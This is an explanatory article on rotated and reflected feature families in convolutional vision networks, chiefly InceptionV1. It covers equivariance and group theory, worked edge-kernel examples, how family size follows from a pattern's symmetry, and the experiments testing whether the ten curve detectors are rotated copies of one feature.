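# Rotated and reflected feature families in convolutional vision networks

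## What is a rotated or reflected feature family?

A rotated or reflected feature family is a set of detectors in an image-recognition network that respond to the same pattern, each at a different orientation or in mirror image. For example, one detector responds to an edge that is bright on the right, and another responds to the same edge after a quarter turn, with the bright side on top. Such families appear in convolutional neural networks trained on ordinary photographs, although nothing in the design of these networks requires them.

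The best-studied case is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues presented in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. The model is old and small by today's standards, but it remains the reference case because interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a trained network do, sorted the detectors in its first five layers by hand in 2020.

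### Convolutional layers and units

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer places a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the number under it and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image resembles the kernel. The layer repeats this across the image, and the sums form a new grid called the kernel's feature map. A simple function then acts on each sum separately. In InceptionV1 that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

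A layer has many kernels, and each makes one detector, or unit (also called a "neuron" or "channel"). The first layer takes the image as input, and each later layer takes the feature maps of the layer before it. Designers choose the number of units in each layer and the size of the kernels. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on labelled photographs.

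A kernel keeps the same weights wherever it lies on the image. This weight sharing is what makes a layer convolutional. A unit in the first layer of InceptionV1 has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights and acts at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions; separate weights at every position would bring the count for that single detector to about 1.8 million. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write the rule as an equation between weights:

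W[(x₁, y₁, a) → (x₂, y₂, b)] = W[(x₁+Δx, y₁+Δy, a) → (x₂+Δx, y₂+Δy, b)]

Here a is a unit in one layer and b is a unit in the next. The equation makes the weight between them depend only on their relative position. No comparable rule ties together the weights of different units in the same layer.

The first five layers of InceptionV1, under the names that the interpretability literature gives them, hold 1,056 units:

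| Layer | Kernel size | Units | Positions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 × 7 | 64 | 112 × 112 |
| conv2d1 | 1 × 1 | 64 | 56 × 56 |
| conv2d2 | 3 × 3 | 192 | 56 × 56 |
| mixed3a | 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 side by side | 256 | 28 × 28 |
| mixed3b | 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 side by side | 480 | 28 × 28 |

The grid of positions shrinks because the first layer moves its kernel two pixels at a time and because pooling steps between some layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The two "mixed" layers also contain a branch that pools first and then applies 1 × 1 kernels.

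### Groups, invariance and equivariance

The vocabulary for transformed copies comes from group theory. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) defines a symmetry group as a set of transformations that leave an object unchanged, where applying any two in succession gives a member of the set and each has an inverse in the set. The rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form such a group, called the cyclic group of four rotations. More generally, the cyclic group of n rotations consists of rotations by multiples of 360/n degrees. Adding n reflections gives the dihedral group of order 2n, so the full symmetry group of the square is the dihedral group of order 8.

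Applying every transformation in a group to one pattern produces the pattern's orbit. An orbit can have fewer members than the group. For example, a horizontal line looks the same after half a turn, so its orbit under rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees has only two members, a horizontal line and a vertical line.

Now let x be an image, g a transformation and f the part of the network that turns an image into activations. The function f is equivariant if, for every image x and every g in the group,

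f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x)

where ρ(g) is a fixed operation on the activations that depends on g and never on x. In words, transforming the image and then running the network gives the same result as running the network first and then applying ρ(g). The operations must also compose as the transformations do, so that two quarter turns in succession have the effect of one half turn: ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h).

Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) does nothing and f(gx) = f(x). Cohen and Welling consider general equivariance more useful inside a network, because invariant features carry no information about whether an object's parts are arranged correctly. Convolutional encoders appear to move from equivariance towards invariance with depth, according to *SEIS* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring the two properties separately.

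In a rotated or reflected feature family, ρ(g) is a permutation of units. The activation values stay the same and change places.

### Four edge kernels

The Sobel kernel, a hand-designed edge detector from the 1960s, illustrates the permutation. K1 below is the version that responds to brightness on the right, and each later kernel is the previous one rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise.

```
K1 (right)     K2 (top)       K3 (left)      K4 (bottom)
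-1  0  1        1  2  1        1  0 -1       -1 -2 -1
-2  0  2        0  0  0        2  0 -2        0  0  0
-1  0  1       -1 -2 -1        1  0 -1        1  2  1
```

On a 3 × 3 patch with ones in its right column and zeros elsewhere, K1 gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, K2 gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, K3 gives −4 and K4 gives 0. After ReLU, the four responses are (4, 0, 0, 0). Rotating the patch a quarter turn anticlockwise moves the ones to the top row and changes the responses to (0, 4, 0, 0). The next two turns give (0, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4), and a fourth returns them to (4, 0, 0, 0).

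The rule holds for every patch, even one that matches no kernel exactly. For example, a patch with three bright pixels in the top right corner (two in the top row and one below the corner) gives (3, 3, 0, 0). After a quarter turn, it gives (0, 3, 3, 0). So ρ for a quarter turn takes (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) to (a₄, a₁, a₂, a₃).

Similarly, mirroring a patch left to right swaps the responses of K1 and K3 and leaves those of K2 and K4 unchanged. Because the edge has a mirror axis, reflections add no new members to its orbit, so four kernels cover all eight operations in the dihedral group of order 8. A pattern without a mirror axis, such as an S-shaped curve, has a mirror image that no rotation can produce, so a complete family needs separate left-handed and right-handed members.

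A single Sobel kernel does not suffice. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) confirmed this in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* using all 65,536 possible two-valued images of 4 × 4 pixels. They scored from 0 to 1 how far a coarsened filter output for an image and the output for its rotated copy determine each other. A Laplacian kernel, which looks the same after every quarter turn, scored 1 at every rotation. The Sobel kernel scored 1 at 180 degrees, where its output only changes sign, but 0.195 at 90 and 270 degrees. Adding ReLU after the kernel would break the match at 180 degrees too, because ReLU erases the negative values. K3 supplies the lost values, because its output is positive exactly where K1's is negative.

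ReLU also explains why the operation on the units is a permutation. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) consider an invertible matrix A that acts on the sums before ReLU and an invertible matrix B that acts on the outputs after it. If ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x, then A and B are the same matrix, which can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive factor. The equation fails if the matrix mixes units. For example, adding the sums 1 and −1 before ReLU gives 0, but adding them after ReLU gives 1. The result covers only linear operations before ReLU that have a linear equivalent after it, so other arrangements may be possible.

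### Built-in translation, learned copies and invariant answers

People use "equivariance" and "invariance" loosely for several properties of a vision network that do not imply one another.

Convolutional networks are translation equivariant because of their architecture, meaning that when a photograph shifts, the feature maps shift with it. Cohen and Welling derive this from weight sharing without assuming particular weight values, so it also holds for networks with random weights. In practice, equivariance can fail, and Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, identify image borders and pooling as the usual causes. The coarser grid of later layers also limits it. One step on the mixed3a grid spans eight pixels of the photograph, so an eight-pixel shift moves the maps by one step, but a three-pixel shift has no exact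 counterpart.

The same algebra gives a weaker result for rotation. Cohen and Welling show that applying a kernel to a rotated image produces the same map as applying the inversely rotated kernel to the upright image and then rotating the output. A single map is therefore not equivariant in general. But if the layer also contains the rotated kernel as another unit, the whole stack of maps is equivariant, so rotating the image rotates every map and exchanges the units. Whether the layer contains that kernel depends on training. InceptionV1 learned ten units that respond to curves at different orientations, but its architecture would also have allowed ten unrelated detectors. Designers can instead build in the rotated or reflected copies with group convolution, which shares weights over rotations or reflections as well as positions, but InceptionV1 has no such layers.

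A classifier's final answer can still depend on an image's rotation even when its early layers contain rotated copies of the same feature. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports that rotating ImageNet photographs by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 55% for vehicles and 50% for buildings, which mostly appear in one pose, but by only 4% for invertebrates, whose training photographs show them at many angles. In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), networks trained only on upright handwritten digits were less accurate on rotated ones. Their accuracy fell by about 55%, to roughly 40%, compared with 10% for guessing. Later layers can use "curve facing up" and "curve facing left" as evidence for different objects, which is sensible for recognizing a car or a house.

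A network can also be invariant without holding rotated copies of a feature. Bökman and Kahl describe a case in which every image contains some important feature at several orientations. A network that detects the feature at only one orientation already gives an invariant answer on such images, so it doesn't need the copies. However, in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved that a network's layers must be equivariant, under some operation on the activations, if two conditions hold. The network's function must fix its weights up to certain harmless symmetries (such as reordering units), and the network as a whole must be exactly equivariant. Whether deep ReLU networks meet the first condition is an open problem, and no network trained on photographs meets the second.

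### Why real families are approximate

The four Sobel kernels form a perfect family because a square grid maps onto itself under quarter turns. Other rotations, such as 45 degrees, move some pixels to positions between grid points, so the values on the grid must be interpolated. On a 3 × 3 patch, the closest match to the right-bright edge turned by 45 degrees is the bright corner from the example above. Its responses are (3, 3, 0, 0), which is not a reordering of the edge's responses, (4, 0, 0, 0).

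The number of rotated copies can also be incompatible with the pixel grid. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) describes an example in the histogram of oriented gradients, a hand-designed image descriptor that counts edge directions in small cells of an image. Flipping the image permutes the descriptor's entries exactly, but a quarter turn does so only approximately, because most versions sort directions into nine bins, which do not map onto themselves under a quarter turn. Ten evenly spaced curve units would have the same problem, since they would be 36 degrees apart and a quarter turn would move each one halfway between two others. Apart from no rotation at all, only a half turn would map both the units and the pixel grid onto themselves.

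Even without a pixel grid, the responses of a finite set of ReLU units could not vary exactly with rotation at every angle. In *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations*, Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024) prove that networks with activation functions of this kind can be exactly equivariant to continuous rotation only by being invariant to it. If rotation permutes the units, a very small rotation must leave every unit in place, because it should change the activations very little and a permutation cannot move a unit part of the way. Large rotations are successions of small ones, so they must leave every unit in place too. Positive scale factors do not help, because a factor that grew with the angle would not return to 1 after a full turn. A family whose responses vary with the angle can at best be exact at a finite set of angles and a good approximation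 between them.

Training also introduces irregularities. Olah and colleagues report "holes" in some InceptionV1 families, where a member the pattern calls for is missing. If K3 were missing from the example, a patch bright on its left side would produce (0, 0, 0), and none of the remaining units would detect it. They also warn that one member may have slightly different connections from the others, or a small exception of its own, so an explanation of one unit may not fully apply to the rest. Some families do not fit the mathematical definition because the transformations that relate their members do not form a group or do not correspond to any simple operation on the image, so these members can be described at most as approximately transformed copies.

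### Equivariance without copies

Lenc and Vedaldi note that any representation from which the image can be recovered is equivariant in the broad sense, because one can reconstruct the image, rotate it, and compute the representation again. This procedure defines a map on the activations, but the map may be very complicated. They therefore ask for a map that is simple, for example linear, and the same for every image.

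Even a simple linear map does not require copies. From the four edge responses, form these combinations:

- s = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄
- d₁ = a₁ − a₃
- d₂ = a₂ − a₄
- t = a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄

A quarter turn leaves s unchanged, reverses the sign of t and takes the pair (d₁, d₂) to (−d₂, d₁). These four numbers contain the same information as the original responses and change just as predictably, but s and t are not rotated copies of anything else in the set. A ReLU unit could not output t directly, since t can be negative, but a later layer can compute t as a weighted sum.

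Shahverdi and colleagues found something close to this in small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs, with an extra penalty that encouraged the networks to treat an image and its mirror image consistently. With the activation function Tanh, many first-layer units had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the sign reversed, and most of the rest were themselves symmetric. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the network trained to reproduce its input instead relied heavily on pairs of units with opposite weights. Subtracting the outputs of such a pair restores the original sum, because GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x, so the network can pass information through the activation function unchanged, without permuting units. The researchers then fitted the best linear map from the activations for an image to those for its mirror image. After the first activation function,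 the map's relative error was 0.40 in the GELU network and 0.029 in the Tanh network. One linear layer later, the error in the GELU network was 0.11. ReLU satisfies the same identity, so a network like InceptionV1 could also carry information about orientation or handedness without a matching set of transformed units.

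## Which families have been found, and in which layers?

In 2020, Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI sorted the early units of InceptionV1 into groups. For each unit, they looked at the photographs that activated it most, its weights to the neighbouring layers, and a feature visualization, which is an image gradually changed from random noise until it activates the unit strongly. A few kinds of unit were later covered in separate articles, but they spent only a few minutes on many units. They suspect that some of their groups are real, but they call many others categories of convenience or have little confidence in them.

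The cataloguers sorted the units by hand because Network Dissection, an automatic method that matches units to labelled concepts in images, often matched units in mixed3b weakly to whole objects, which such an early layer is unlikely to detect. For example, its closest match for unit 372 was cats, but the cataloguers concluded that the unit detects whiskers pointing left.

In his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his group had covered about 80% of early vision. Across the whole network, the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units well. Gorton (2024) studied the five early vision layers again with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of learned directions, and allowed up to eight directions per unit in mixed3a and mixed3b. Such methods have revealed curve detectors that were missing from the individual units, according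 to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), so a list of units is not a complete list of features.

### The first five layers

Most units in conv2d0 are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors. The two groups make up 85% of the layer, or about 54 of its 64 units, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the catalogue. A colour-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges. Across the stripes, its weights follow

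w(x) = exp(−x²/2σ²) cos(2πfx + φ)

where σ sets the width of the patch, f sets how closely the stripes are spaced, and φ shifts the stripes within the patch. With φ = 0, a bright stripe lies in the middle and the filter responds to a thin bright line. With φ = 90 degrees, one side is bright and the other dark, so the filter responds to an edge. The textbook chapter *Filter Banks* calls these the cosine and sine phases.

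Gabor filters in InceptionV1 and other vision models almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. As with the Sobel kernels K1 and K3, each filter preserves the responses that ReLU sets to zero in the other. For an edge detector, the negative is also a copy rotated by 180 degrees. The two line detectors in a pair differ by a reversal of contrast, which rotation cannot produce, because a filter for bright lines still detects bright lines when rotated, while its negative detects dark lines.

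The first-layer filters in InceptionV1 are messier than those in other models. The cataloguers guess that little of the training signal reached the early layers, since the model predates techniques such as batch normalization, which keeps activations in a steady range during training. A later version of InceptionV1 with batch normalization has cleaner filters, and Olah and colleagues note that many of these differ only in rotation, scale or hue.

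In conv2d1, many units are complex Gabors, which respond to an edge at one orientation, largely regardless of its exact position and which side is dark. They add up the outputs of several Gabor filters in conv2d0, including pairs of opposite sign. Suppose sliding a striped pattern past a filter gives an output of cos θ before the ReLU, where θ marks the position of the stripes. The filter and its negative together contribute ReLU(cos θ) + ReLU(−cos θ) = |cos θ|, which still falls to zero twice in each cycle. A second pair shifted by a quarter of a cycle contributes |sin θ|, which keeps the total between 1 and about 1.41. Learned weights are less regular, but the calculation explains why the response varies so little with position. Because a complex Gabor responds the same way to an edge and to that edge rotated by 180 degrees, its family repeats after 180 degrees instead of 360.

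Line detectors make up about 25% of conv2d2, or roughly 48 units, and respond more strongly to one longer line than to a set of stripes. The same layer has detectors for tiny curves, corners and diverging lines, a single detector for very tiny circles, and units for hatch textures and colour centre-surround patterns. Many of the shape detectors respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern.

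Mixed3a has a wider variety of families than earlier layers, including detectors for curves, small circles, triangles and eyes. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in this layer that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other. Colour detectors in earlier layers compare one colour with a nearly opposite one, while many from mixed3a onwards compare a colour with the absence of colour.

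The best-known family is the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. *Curve Detectors* reports from experiments with rotated curves that together they span all orientations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the radius of the curves they respond to as around 60 pixels. It does not count units for circles, spirals or S-shapes as curve detectors, even though these use curves. Other families in mixed3b detect boundaries between objects, divots (sharp curves that stick out) and fur that parts in a particular direction. The fur detectors probably exist because ImageNet has so many categories of dog. Many other units in the layer fit no neat group, including some that appear to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to much else.

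Some evidence suggests that the main groups in mixed3b are more than convenient labels. Olah and colleagues trained another network, loosely based on InceptionV1, whose design gave half of the units 16 rotated copies each and made the other half insensitive to rotation. In its version of mixed3b, they again found curve, boundary, divot and oriented fur detectors. This evidence is modest because the network's accuracy was very poor and the researchers who judged the resemblance already knew the original groups. The rotated copies were also built into the design, so the experiment can't show whether they arise on their own, only which patterns appear in rotated families.

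### Why families differ in size

The symmetry of a pattern determines how many distinct copies it can have. Suppose a group contains N transformations, and k of them, including "do nothing", leave the pattern unchanged. If a transformation g produces a certain copy, then applying any of those k first and g afterwards produces the same copy, and no other transformation in the group does. Each copy therefore arises in exactly k ways, so there are N/k distinct copies, a result known as the orbit-stabilizer theorem.

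For example, take the dihedral group of order 16, which consists of eight rotations in steps of 45 degrees and eight reflections:

| Pattern | Rotations that leave it unchanged | Reflections that leave it unchanged | Distinct copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-shaped hook | 1 | 0 | 16/1 = 16 |
| Edge with one bright side | 1 | 1 | 16/2 = 8 |
| Symmetric arc | 1 | 1 | 16/2 = 8 |
| S-curve | 2 | 0 | 16/2 = 8 |
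| Line | 2 | 2 | 16/4 = 4 |
| Square hatch texture | 4 | 4 | 16/8 = 2 |
| Circle | 8 | 8 | 16/16 = 1 |

A line looks the same after a 180-degree rotation and a hatch texture after 90, so their families are small. The arc and the S-curve each have eight copies. An arc's eight rotations give the complete family because its mirror image is already one of them. For example, "(" becomes ")" either in a mirror or after half a turn. An S-curve looks the same after half a turn, so its eight rotations give only four distinct copies. Its mirror image, which resembles a rounded Z, is not among them, and rotating it gives another four.

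The range of orientations a family must cover depends on the symmetry of the unit's response, which can differ from the symmetry of the picture. High-low frequency detectors distinguish which side has the fine texture, so they have the symmetry of an edge with one bright side and their family must cover the full 360 degrees. Boundary detectors in mixed3b respond mostly the same way regardless of the direction of the change. A straight boundary detector therefore has the symmetry of a line, and its family needs only half as many members at the same spacing.

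Families with the same symmetry can have different spacing between orientations. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors have the same symmetry, but InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in mixed3b and fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. Families can also have missing members or uneven gaps, so you can't identify the symmetry group from the number of units alone.

### Copies in different hues

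Colour detectors have copies that differ by a shift in hue, which moves every colour the same distance around the colour wheel. A shift of 120 degrees is exact on a digital photograph because it only swaps the red, green and blue channels, while smaller shifts mix them.

A colour centre-surround unit detects one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it. Rotation does not change this pattern, so the members of the family differ only in hue. Olah and colleagues found such units as late as the seventh or even eighth layer of InceptionV1.

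Colour-contrast units vary in both hue and orientation. Write (h, θ) for the unit that detects hue h on the side facing direction θ and the opposite hue on the other side. Shifting both hues by 180 degrees exchanges the two sides, and so does half a turn:

(h + 180, θ) = (h, θ + 180)

Adding 180 degrees to the hue in this equation gives (h, θ) = (h + 180, θ + 180), because a hue shift of 360 degrees changes nothing. Each unit therefore has two labels. For example, suppose green is 120 degrees, magenta is 300 degrees, and direction 0 is right. A unit with green on the right and magenta on the left can be labeled (120, 0) by its green side or (300, 180) by its magenta side.

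The full set of these units forms a torus, the surface of a ring. To see this, replace the two labels with

- u = h + θ
- v = h − θ

where both are angles, so that 360 counts as 0. Adding 180 to both h and θ changes u by 360 and v by 0, so the two labels of a unit give the same u and v. In the example, both labels give u = 120 and v = 120. Conversely, u and v determine the unit. Their sum is 2h, which fixes h except for a possible 180 degrees, and adding 180 to h then forces the same change in θ. Since u and v can take any values independently, the set of units consists of one full circle for each value of another full circle, which is a torus.

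Olah and colleagues chart the same set with orientation running through 360 degrees and hue through only 180. Joining the two orientation edges makes a tube. The top row of the chart continues in the bottom row with orientation shifted by 180 degrees, so the ends of the tube join after a half turn. The tube still closes into an ordinary ring. Joining the ends as mirror images would instead give a Klein bottle, a closed surface on which left and right cannot be told apart consistently.

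The counting rule also applies here. Six hues and eight orientations give 48 combined shifts. Two of these leave a colour-contrast pattern unchanged (no shift, and a shift of 180 degrees in both hue and orientation), so a complete family has 48/2 = 24 members. All eight rotations leave a centre-surround pattern unchanged, so its family has 48/8 = 6 members.

### Mirror pairs in the middle layers

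Olah and colleagues report that rotated copies become less prominent in the middle layers of InceptionV1, while left-right mirror pairs become quite common. For example, one unit detects a dog's snout pointing left and another detects a snout pointing right. In another pair, one unit detects a human to the left of an animal and the other detects a human to the right. The relevant group now contains only two transformations, "do nothing" and the left-right mirror. Under this group, a snout in profile has two copies, while a face seen from the front has only one. A plausible reason for the shift is that animals in photographs face both ways but are rarely upside down.

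The researchers also list S-curves among the mirror pairs, but these are weak evidence of a change with depth, because S-shape detectors already appear in mixed3b and a complete family of rotated and reflected S-curves contains mirror pairs in any layer.

*Zoom In* describes separate pathways for detecting left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which persist over three layers before later units combine them. According to Olah, removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

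A similar loss of rotated copies appears in VGG19, another ImageNet classifier. *Soft Rotation Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (Castro, Pereira and Cardoso) includes feature visualizations in which many units of VGG19's fourth convolutional layer detect the same feature at different orientations. In the last convolutional layer, units either prefer a single orientation or respond regardless of orientation. The comparison is useful because it comes from a different research group and network, but it consists of example images without counts of each type of unit, and it does not address whether mirror pairs become more common.

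Individual units may give a misleading picture of the middle layers. A layer can represent more features than it has units by using combinations of units, which is called superposition. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* describes superposition as apparently prevalent in mixed4a to mixed4e. For example, *Zoom In* describes a car detector in mixed4c and shows that the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Rotated features could be spread out in the same way. So although the decline in rotated units is reasonably well supported, it doesn't establish an equal decline in rotated features.

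### Scale, snout length and camera perspective

Olah and colleagues also use "equivariance" for several other kinds of variation, including scale. Circle detectors come in many sizes, but the small ones are usually in early layers and the large ones in later layers. Enlarging a circle therefore moves the response to a different layer, not to another unit in the same layer. Repeated enlargement, unlike repeated rotation, never returns to the original size, so a finite set of scaled detectors has a smallest and a largest member and cannot form a cycle. Scaling is at least well defined for any image, so "approximate equivariance over a limited range" is a fair description of several layers taken together.

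The term "equivariance" fits some other families less well, because it requires an operation that applies to every image. Some units detect the same dog head with a short or a long snout, and others detect human and dog versions of the same feature. Lengthening the snout cannot be applied to a photograph of a car. In a network trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, some units differ by camera perspective. Changing the perspective is physically possible, but the new view may include surfaces that the original photograph does not show, so the original pixels do not determine it.

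The researchers acknowledge that these cases are not equivariance in the classical sense, but consider them essentially the same phenomenon. Their broader use of the term is practical because understanding one unit helps to explain its relatives, but the word "family" already conveys that. *Zoom In* defines a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. This definition includes short and long snouts without implying a group of transformations, though it excludes circles of different sizes if they are in different layers. "Equivariance" is more informative when reserved for rotation, reflection, hue and, with the limits above, scale, because readers can then predict from the term how the units respond to a transformed image.

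### Other convolutional networks

Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors dominate the first layer of every vision model that Olah and colleagues had looked at. They also report finding curve detectors in later layers of every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. *Zoom In* shows examples of curve and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three image classifiers with different architectures. But the researchers call their evidence anecdotal, and Olah lists how consistently the same features form across models as an open question.

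The most specific comparison between networks is for high-low frequency detectors, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* identifies in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. They appear at a relative depth (layer index divided by total number of layers) of 29% to 33% in these three networks and about 33% in InceptionV1. The preferred orientations vary somewhat, but each network's family covers the full 360 degrees. The detectors are individual units, so the match does not depend on choosing a convenient combination of units.

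In a version of AlexNet trained on a different set of photographs, Places, the researchers found candidates for only three directions of the high-low transition (down to up, left to right, and up to down). They describe these candidates as approximate and do not claim a complete family.

For these comparisons, researchers looked in other networks for units similar to known InceptionV1 features. This method can show that a family recurs, but not how much of another network consists of families, and it would miss families that InceptionV1 lacks. Units can also respond similarly while detecting different things, as a fur texture detector and a dog body detector often would when shown the same photographs. *Zoom In* therefore proposes a stricter test, which involves finding matching features in several layers of several networks and showing that similar weights connect them. High-low frequency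 detectors pass part of this test, since in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 they also combine a high-frequency and a low-frequency component from an earlier layer. For curve detectors, the comparison in *Zoom In* shows example units from each network but not their weights.

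## Are the curve detectors really rotated copies of one feature?

Researchers have studied the ten curve units in mixed3b more closely than any other family in InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues reported the main experiments in *Curve Detectors* (2020). They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They picked curves as a test case because most researchers accept that networks learn edge detectors, while many doubt that units in later layers detect anything a person could name. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and a computer can draw them in any size and position.

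Calling the ten units a rotated family involves three claims: they respond to the same pattern, they differ only in its orientation, and together they cover every orientation. If θ is the orientation of a curve and θᵢ is the orientation that unit i responds to most, exact copies would satisfy

rᵢ(θ) = r(θ − θᵢ)

with the same function r for all ten units. A graph of a unit's response against orientation is its tuning curve, so the equation requires ten tuning curves of the same height and shape, each shifted sideways by a different amount. It does not say how large the shifts are. Full coverage also requires the preferred orientations to lie close enough together that some unit responds at every θ.

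### Rotated photographs

Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that strongly activate one curve unit, rotated them, and recorded all ten units at each angle, which gave a joint tuning curve. As the photographs turn, the original unit's response fades and the unit with the next orientation starts to respond. Each unit's response curve is roughly bell-shaped around its preferred orientation.

The result is informative because the researchers chose the photographs for their effect on one unit, without regard to the other nine. If another unit in the group detected fur instead, we would not expect these photographs to activate it at any angle. However, rotating a photograph also rotates its textures, shadows and objects, so the result does not isolate the curve as the cause. A unit that detected both curves and fur would also pass, because the test only uses images that already activate a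 curve detector.

### Drawn curves and angles

To remove textures and objects, the researchers rendered arcs with different orientations and radii, a method they took from neuroscience. Pasupathy and Connor (2001) tested cells in V4, an area of the visual cortex, with 366 closed shapes assembled from convex and concave pieces. Most of the cells responded to many different shapes, as long as the shapes had a certain kind of boundary at a certain position. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, reported similar tuning in a network trained to classify images. This makes curve-sensitive units in InceptionV1 less surprising, but it isn't evidence that they come in rotated copies.

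In InceptionV1, the most effective arcs raised a curve unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, which would be essentially impossible under a normal distribution. Extreme values are less rare in the one unit whose distribution the researchers describe, because its positive activations fall off exponentially. Even so, the drawn arcs drove these units far beyond their usual range. The most effective arcs had about the same orientation and curvature as the unit's feature visualization.

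The researchers plotted the response against orientation and radius and got a triangle. Tightly curved arcs activated a unit over a wide range of orientations, and nearly straight ones over a narrow range, because a tighter arc can be rotated further and still contain a piece in the preferred direction. An arc of length L and radius R turns through L/R radians, so a 60-pixel stretch of a curve turns through about 57 degrees if the radius is 60 pixels, but about 14 degrees if the radius is 240 pixels.

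Curve units also respond partially to straight edges, which are arcs of infinite radius, so they might detect any shape with an edge in the right direction. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. Rotating an angle produced two bands of activation, one as each side lined up with the tangent of the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the bands met, because there the angle most resembles that curve.

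They then rounded the corner in steps until the angle became a smooth arc. Each rounder shape produced a stronger maximum response than the one before, and the space between the two bands gradually filled in. An edge in the right direction therefore accounts for part of the response, and curvature adds to it. The controls cover a narrower range of shapes than Pasupathy and Connor used, and Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge that they could not systematically draw every possible shape. Even so, angles are a good control because they contain edges in the right directions without the smooth bend.

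Other drawings varied the colour of the curve and whether the shape was filled in. The researchers conclude that colour, brightness and texture have little effect on how curve units respond. This matters for the family claim because if each of the ten units required a different colour, they would differ in more than orientation. However, *Zoom In* notes that the units respond more when the two sides of the curve have different colours. Both findings can hold if a colour difference strengthens the response but the particular hues matter little.

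### One unit in everyday photographs

Drawn curves show what can activate a unit, but not what usually does. To find out, Cammarata and colleagues studied unit 379 of mixed3b (3b:379). They limited this part of the study to one unit because the analysis required a lot of manual work, but they expected the core ideas to apply to all ten curve detectors.

The unit's average activation before ReLU is about −200, and it is positive in only 11% of cases across the dataset. Clocks are common among the photographs that activate it most, so a reader who looked only at those could mistake it for a clock detector. Cammarata therefore labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Because strong activations are rare, the researchers had sampled a fixed number of images from each activation range of width 100. He used four labels:

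- **Curve:** a curve close to the unit's preferred orientation that crosses most of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar curve with a clear defect, such as being too flat or interrupted by an angle.
- **Unrelated:** no curve.
- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

The labels matched the activations well. The strongest activations came from curves, weaker ones often from imperfect curves, and the most negative from opposing curves. However, the sample heavily overrepresents strong activations. When each activation range is weighted by how often it occurs in the dataset, strong activations almost disappear, and most images labelled as curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and to how rare clear curves are.

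They preferred to weight each activation by its size as well as its frequency. The average activation is

E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

where p(a) is the share of cases with activation a, so each level contributes a · p(a). For example, if an activation of 50 is 20 times as common as one of 500, the weaker level contributes twice as much in total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's expected activation.

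That leaves 45% for images labelled as unrelated or opposing. After hundreds of images, Cammarata began to see afterimages, which made subtle curves hard to judge. The researchers also generated pictures of what had activated the unit in particular photographs, and many of these revealed faint curves he had missed. This suggests the true share is above 55%, but the pictures are not an independent check. They depict the patterns that mixed3a units respond to, and the mixed3a units that feed 379 mainly detect lines and smaller curves. The pictures might therefore show a curve where the photograph contains only scattered fragments of one.

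Cammarata couldn't fit his labels to the activations because they were hidden from him. But he knew the hypothesis, and with only one person's labels, we can't tell how often a second person would disagree. The labels are good evidence that strong responses in unit 379 come from curves at its preferred orientation. They are no direct evidence about the other nine units, any of which could have a secondary trigger that 379 lacks. The joint tuning curve and the drawings cover the other units too, but they show only that the units respond alike to curves.

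Feature visualization provides partial evidence that the curve units respond only to curves. Images optimized to activate these units always contained curves, even when the researchers also optimized for variety. A second trigger as effective as curves would probably have appeared in these images, but a weaker one might not have, and *Zoom In* accepts that the units could have rare secondary triggers.

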